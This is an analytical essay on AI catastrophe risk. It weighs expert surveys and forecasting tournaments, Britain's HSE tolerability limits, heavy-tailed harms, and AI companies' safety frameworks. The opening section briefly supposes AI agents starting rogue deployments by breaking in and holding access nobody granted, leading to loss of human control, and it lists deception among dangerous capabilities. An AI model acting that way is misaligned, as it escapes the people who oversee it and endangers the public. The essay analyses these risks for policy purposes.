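The disagreement is largely about whether a harm depends on society adopting AI or only on access and speed. Gradual disempowerment depends on adoption, because officials and managers have to hand over the work to AI. But an attacker with a capable model can use it against a hospital whose computers are on the internet, even if the hospital has never bought an AI product.

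A hospital won't let an agent prescribe drugs if it succeeds half the time, or even 80% of the time, but a criminal who can try a thousand targets may accept a 50% success rate. The OpenAI and Google figures are therefore better evidence that AI will spread slowly through careful institutions than that attacks will stay small.

Slow adoption also delays defences, as with the hospital that takes a year to replace an old system. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for resilience requires institutions to adopt defences much faster than they normally adopt anything else.

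A lasting loss of control falls somewhere between the two. An agent can start a rogue deployment by breaking in, but in Cotra's scenario it ends up with power because people have come to depend on AI. That dependence may not take decades to develop, because her scenario begins inside an AI company, and few organizations adopt AI faster. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. But OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Staff could in principle keep those decisions even if agents did nearly all the other work.

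Several observations over the next year or two would help show which side is closer to the truth.

| What to watch | Result that would favour a short margin | Result that would favour a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Success on real work at OpenAI and Google | The 80% horizon starts doubling every few months | It stays under an hour while METR's horizon keeps rising |
| The speed of AI research | Unredacted data from several companies show it still accelerating | It levels off as computing power runs short |
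| Open-ended judgment | Models design tests that METR's staff want to use | They still design none, after several new generations |
| Open-weight models with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills | Losses from attacks rise sharply within months of release | Losses grow no faster than before, as defenders keep up |
| Access that nobody granted | Agents stay in systems after a serious effort to remove them | Companies detect and stop them within hours |

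The research forecast can be checked at the start of 2028. If there has been no substantial slowdown by then and the leading companies still depend on their best human researchers, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about 2027. If the companies no longer need those researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals and governments will change slowly, but people would be doing much less of the work of building AI.

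## How likely do experts think catastrophe is, and how likely is too likely?

A forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2027 predicts when AI will gain an ability, without estimating the probability of serious harm. The most detailed recent source on that probability is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. For the risk they rated highest, the average answer was 21.5%.

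### What the 272 experts estimated

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team tracked 826 invitations, which brought in 163 of the participants. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form.

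Of the 24 risks, each person rated only those in which they claimed expertise. 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance. Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as they are and add no new precautions against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

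| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the average | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
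| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average above 10%. With mitigations, only five did, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. The experts apparently think ordinary precautions could remove nearly half of the worst risks. But the survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured a few company promises and another an international treaty.

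The experts' answers varied much more than the intervals in the table, which show only how precisely the survey measured the average. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions differed most on how much probability to give to catastrophe. They don't give a median for it, but the interval allows a rough estimate of the spread. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so a spread larger than the average means many people gave low answers and a smaller group gave very high ones. For instance, if 96 people said 8% and 24 said 75%, the average would be 21.4% and the spread would be about right, but the median would be 8%.

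The choice of average can matter even in a small group. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, collected four estimates of the chance of a third world war: 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The ordinary average is 18% and the median is 11%. The team used a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight, and got 15%.

The ordinary average may still be the right one to use. A minister who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use it, because the high answers might be correct. The median is better if the high answers come mostly from people who joined the survey because they were already alarmed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The volunteers also rated only their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. But they all answered before the break-ins of 2026, and might give higher numbers now.

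### Why 21.5% isn't the chance of a million deaths

The survey counted ten kinds of harm, and any one of them could make an outcome catastrophic. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would losses above $100 billion, several countries without power, or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied. The published percentages therefore combine all ten kinds of harm, and readers cannot separate out the share that involves mass death.

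The distinction is easily lost in the retelling. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with odds of about 20% that AI would acquire dangerous skills with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will get the wrong idea.

The financial line is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The world produces $100 billion of goods and services in about seven hours. The question also didn't require a single event, so losses could add up over the five years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, which would come to nearly $105 billion over five years in one country. If AI were responsible for enough of the world's fraud, the losses could pass the financial line without any single day that people would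 call a catastrophe.

The scale describes losses above $100 billion as "economic collapse", so some experts may have had something much worse than a $100 billion loss in mind. One participant complained that the survey didn't make clear whether harm meant all the damage involving AI or only the damage that wouldn't have happened without it. For fraud, which was common long before chatbots, the two amounts could be very different.

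The risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. An AI race does no damage by itself but makes accidents more likely. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they mostly described the same few disasters, it might be little more than 21.5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the percentages, and the survey did not include a question about the overall chance.

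A list of categories can also leave something out. One Samotsvety forecaster remarked that the team rated causes missing from its list among the most probable sources of catastrophe, although it had tried hard to think of everything.

### What forecasters say about narrower questions

Forecasting tournaments use stricter definitions and usually report medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 88 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 30 AI experts. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

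The institute asked about deaths on the same scale in May and June 2026, this time in two imagined futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups put the chance of it happening by 2031, assuming it happens at all, at one in four. For the experts, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), although multiplying medians is only approximate.

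| Who answered | What they were asked about | By about 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 272 experts, average | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Not asked |
| 2026 panel, experts | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 16% by 2031 | Not asked |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | Over a tenth of humanity dead | 1% | 10% |
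| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Over a tenth of humanity dead | 0.35% | 12% |
| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | Over a tenth of humanity dead | 0.08% | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Over a tenth of humanity dead | 0.01% | 2.13% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Any single AI-driven event that kills a million people or does more than $100 billion in damage also meets the 2026 panel's much lower threshold, so it can't be more likely than an event that meets that threshold. Yet the 272 experts gave the higher probability. This must be partly because their figure includes harms that build up gradually or have no price, and because it is an average, not a median. They may also have been more worried.

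The bottom four rows cover only the chance of at least 800 million deaths. The estimates for 2030 range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, all far below the survey's headline figure. So most experts can think both that AI will probably do great damage by 2050 and that it very probably won't kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

The estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 differs more than tenfold between a future of slow AI progress and one of rapid progress. The slow future already looks out of date, because AI agents can finish software projects that take skilled people days. But the rapid future also requires machines that can do physical work as well as the best people, and present models are nowhere near that. Panel members who expected more risk from rapid progress argued that it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Others expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into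 acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The superforecasters' record may not carry over to predictions of catastrophe, because they earned it mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Nobody has a record of predicting the end of civilization. The superforecasters have also underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The AI experts underestimated it by less, giving it an 8.6% chance.

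Discussion doesn't easily settle these differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Estimates of "doom" are even less informative, because people often give them without a definition or a date. Axios reports figures from about 20% for Elon Musk to 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". These guesses show that some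 well-informed people take the danger seriously, but the difference between one person's 10% and another's 20% means very little.

### How regulators decide what is too likely

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established ways of governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Checking this claim requires a tolerability line, the highest yearly probability that a regulator accepts for an accident of a given size.

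*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three categories. An unacceptable risk has to be reduced whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary cases. A tolerable risk can continue if it brings benefits and the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. For a member of the public, a risk becomes unacceptable at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year and is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In 2025, HSE announced that it was putting the framework on its website and did not intend to change its principles.

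Those limits apply to the risk to any one person. For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE uses the F-N curve, which plots the expected number of accidents per year that kill at least N people (F) against N. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant is expected to kill 10 or more people once in 1,000 years and 100 or more once in 50,000 years. Those are two points on the plant's curve, and a regulator can check whether either lies above the tolerability line.

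HSE sets one point on that line: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside a cluster of hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk barely tolerable.

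To extend the line to other numbers of deaths, one has to choose a slope. The simplest choice is −1, which means that ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare:

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

This gives a limit of 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths and 1 in 100 million per year for a million deaths. Some regulators think one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each, so they prefer a steeper line. With a slope of −2, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 2 trillion per year.

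The survey's figure covers five years, so it has to become a yearly one first:

1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) ≈ 0.047

That is about 4.7% per year, or 4.7 million times the limit for a million deaths. With mitigations, the 12% becomes 2.5% per year, which is still 2.5 million times the limit.

The risks in these ratios aren't directly comparable. The survey's catastrophe may involve no deaths, and its probability is an average of opinions, whereas a plant's owner can work from records of how often valves and tanks fail. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam. The 4.7% covers all the AI in the world, whereas the criterion covers a single site, and a country with 1,000 chemical sites accepts 1,000 times the risk of one. Extending the criterion from 50 deaths to a million also goes far beyond anything Parliament or the ministers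 considered.

A fairer test compares forecasts that are only about deaths with HSE's limits for one person, which can be applied directly. If an event kills a tenth of humanity, each person has on average a one-in-ten chance of dying in it, so each person's yearly risk is the yearly chance of the event divided by ten. To get yearly chances, the table spreads the 2026 forecasts over four and a half years and the 2022 forecasts over eight. The results are minimums because the forecasters were asked about *more* than a tenth.

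| Forecast for 2030 | Yearly chance of the event | Each person's yearly risk of death | HSE's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1 in 450 | 1 in 4,500 | Unacceptable |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 23,000 | Tolerable, with benefits and precautions |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 56,000 | Tolerable, with benefits and precautions |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800,000 | Tolerable, but only just above broadly acceptable |

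On this test, AI's risk is too high if progress is rapid and might be tolerable otherwise. That result is much less dramatic than a factor of 4.7 million, but the test is too lenient because it treats 800 million deaths at once as no worse than 800 million separate accidents. HSE finds that its limits on risk to one person rarely decide a case, since public concern about large accidents usually matters more. Under the slow-progress forecast, the yearly chance that a tenth of humanity dies is about the same as the chance HSE barely accepts for 50 deaths at one site, which few people would call tolerable.

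HSE's criterion is mainly for hazards that people can choose whether to accept, and people don't choose influenza pandemics. This answers defenders of AI who might point out that the world already lives with risk far above any such limit, since a pandemic like the 1918 influenza could happen again this century.

The defender's better argument is that the benefits could outweigh the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. Suppose that AI had a 90% chance of giving everyone ten more years and a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the average person had 40 years left. The expected gain would be nine years and the expected loss four, for a net gain of five years. HSE's rule would still forbid the gamble, because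 it ignores benefits once a risk is unacceptable.

But the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It also assumes that the only alternative to this gamble is to gain nothing. If slower development could deliver most of the ten years at a tenth of the risk, the gamble would be a bad choice even for people who care only about themselves.

### When rare events cause most of the harm

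Both the tolerability lines and the argument about benefits depend on an estimate of how often very large disasters happen. Past data give poor estimates when the harm has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an event falls slowly as its size increases.

Deaths in wars and epidemics are distributed more like wealth than like height. The tallest person in a room of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the average height, because height has a thin tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, so a billionaire who walks into the room may own more than everyone else combined.

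Imagine a technology that causes three kinds of accident:

| Deaths in one accident | How often | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every year | 10 |
| 1,000 | Once in 50 years | 20 |
| 10 million | Once in 10,000 years | 1,000 |

The expected total is 1,030 deaths per year, and the rarest kind of accident accounts for 97% of them. Yet there is a 99.5% chance that 50 years of records would contain no accident of that kind. A typical 50-year record would show ten deaths each year plus one accident that killed 1,000 people, for an average of 30 deaths per year. A statistician could analyze that record correctly and still underestimate the expected total by a factor of 34.

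If the largest accident happened during those 50 years, the recorded average would be about 200,000 deaths per year, nearly 200 times too high. So the average is badly wrong whether or not the records include that accident, and a few more decades of records would hardly help.

The F-N curve shows when this happens. If a technology's actual curve has a slope of −1, accidents with 10 to 100 deaths cause as many deaths in the long run as those with 1 million to 10 million. If the curve is steeper, small accidents cause most of the deaths and ordinary records are fairly reliable, but if it is flatter, the largest accidents cause most of them. Nobody knows the slope for AI, because all the recorded incidents are at the small end. Because the slope is unknown and the record is short, four years without a catastrophe is little reassurance.

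Heavy tails don't prove that a huge disaster is likely, or even possible. In the example, the once-in-10,000-years figure was invented, and changing it to once in 10 million years lowers the total to 31 deaths per year. The total depends almost entirely on how often the disaster happens, which nobody can measure, so experts with the same evidence can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### Why the companies give no probabilities

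AI companies still have to make decisions about these risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies as they stood in 2025. No policy stated both a level of harm and the probability of that harm the company would accept. The closest policies stated only the harm. xAI's, for example, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. No company explained how it decided what was acceptable. Anthropic's risk reports this year have used words such as "low", which one reader may take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

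Older industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American rule for aircraft, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check this without a billion hours of flying by measuring how often each part fails and calculating the chance that several fail together. If two independent systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

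The main objection to numerical risk limits for AI is that this method doesn't work for it. July's swarm showed that a company can't assume two copies of a model will fail independently. Developers replace their models every few months, so a failure rate measured on one may not apply to the next. A human attacker, unlike a worn valve, looks for the weakest point. Any figure might seem more precise than it is, and a company under commercial pressure could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit.

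Companies often avoid the problem by judging marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to existing danger. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they measure it against different baselines. If each company compares its model with its rivals' latest, every release can look like a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if ten companies in turn each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its contribution small even though together they have added five points.

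The objection about precision is a good reason to distrust a company that claims a 1-in-a-million risk. It is a much weaker reason for a company not to say what risk it would accept, because setting a limit doesn't require the data needed to estimate a risk. A company could announce, for instance, that it won't release a model if its own staff or outside reviewers put the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths above 1 in 10,000. Their estimates might be poor, but outsiders could see the standard, argue that it was too loose, and notice if the company later relaxed it. A company with no stated limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, but outsiders can't tell how much.

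Companies can set limits on estimated risk without replacing the tests they use now. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how such limits could work for AI, argues against making them the only criterion. A company could keep its capability thresholds and use a stated risk limit to decide how strict they should be.

A private company is still an odd choice to set a limit on everyone's risk of death. Parliament discussed the reports on the risk to people living near Canvey Island, and ministers had to take responsibility for the decision. No legislature has yet decided what yearly chance of a million deaths from AI it would accept.
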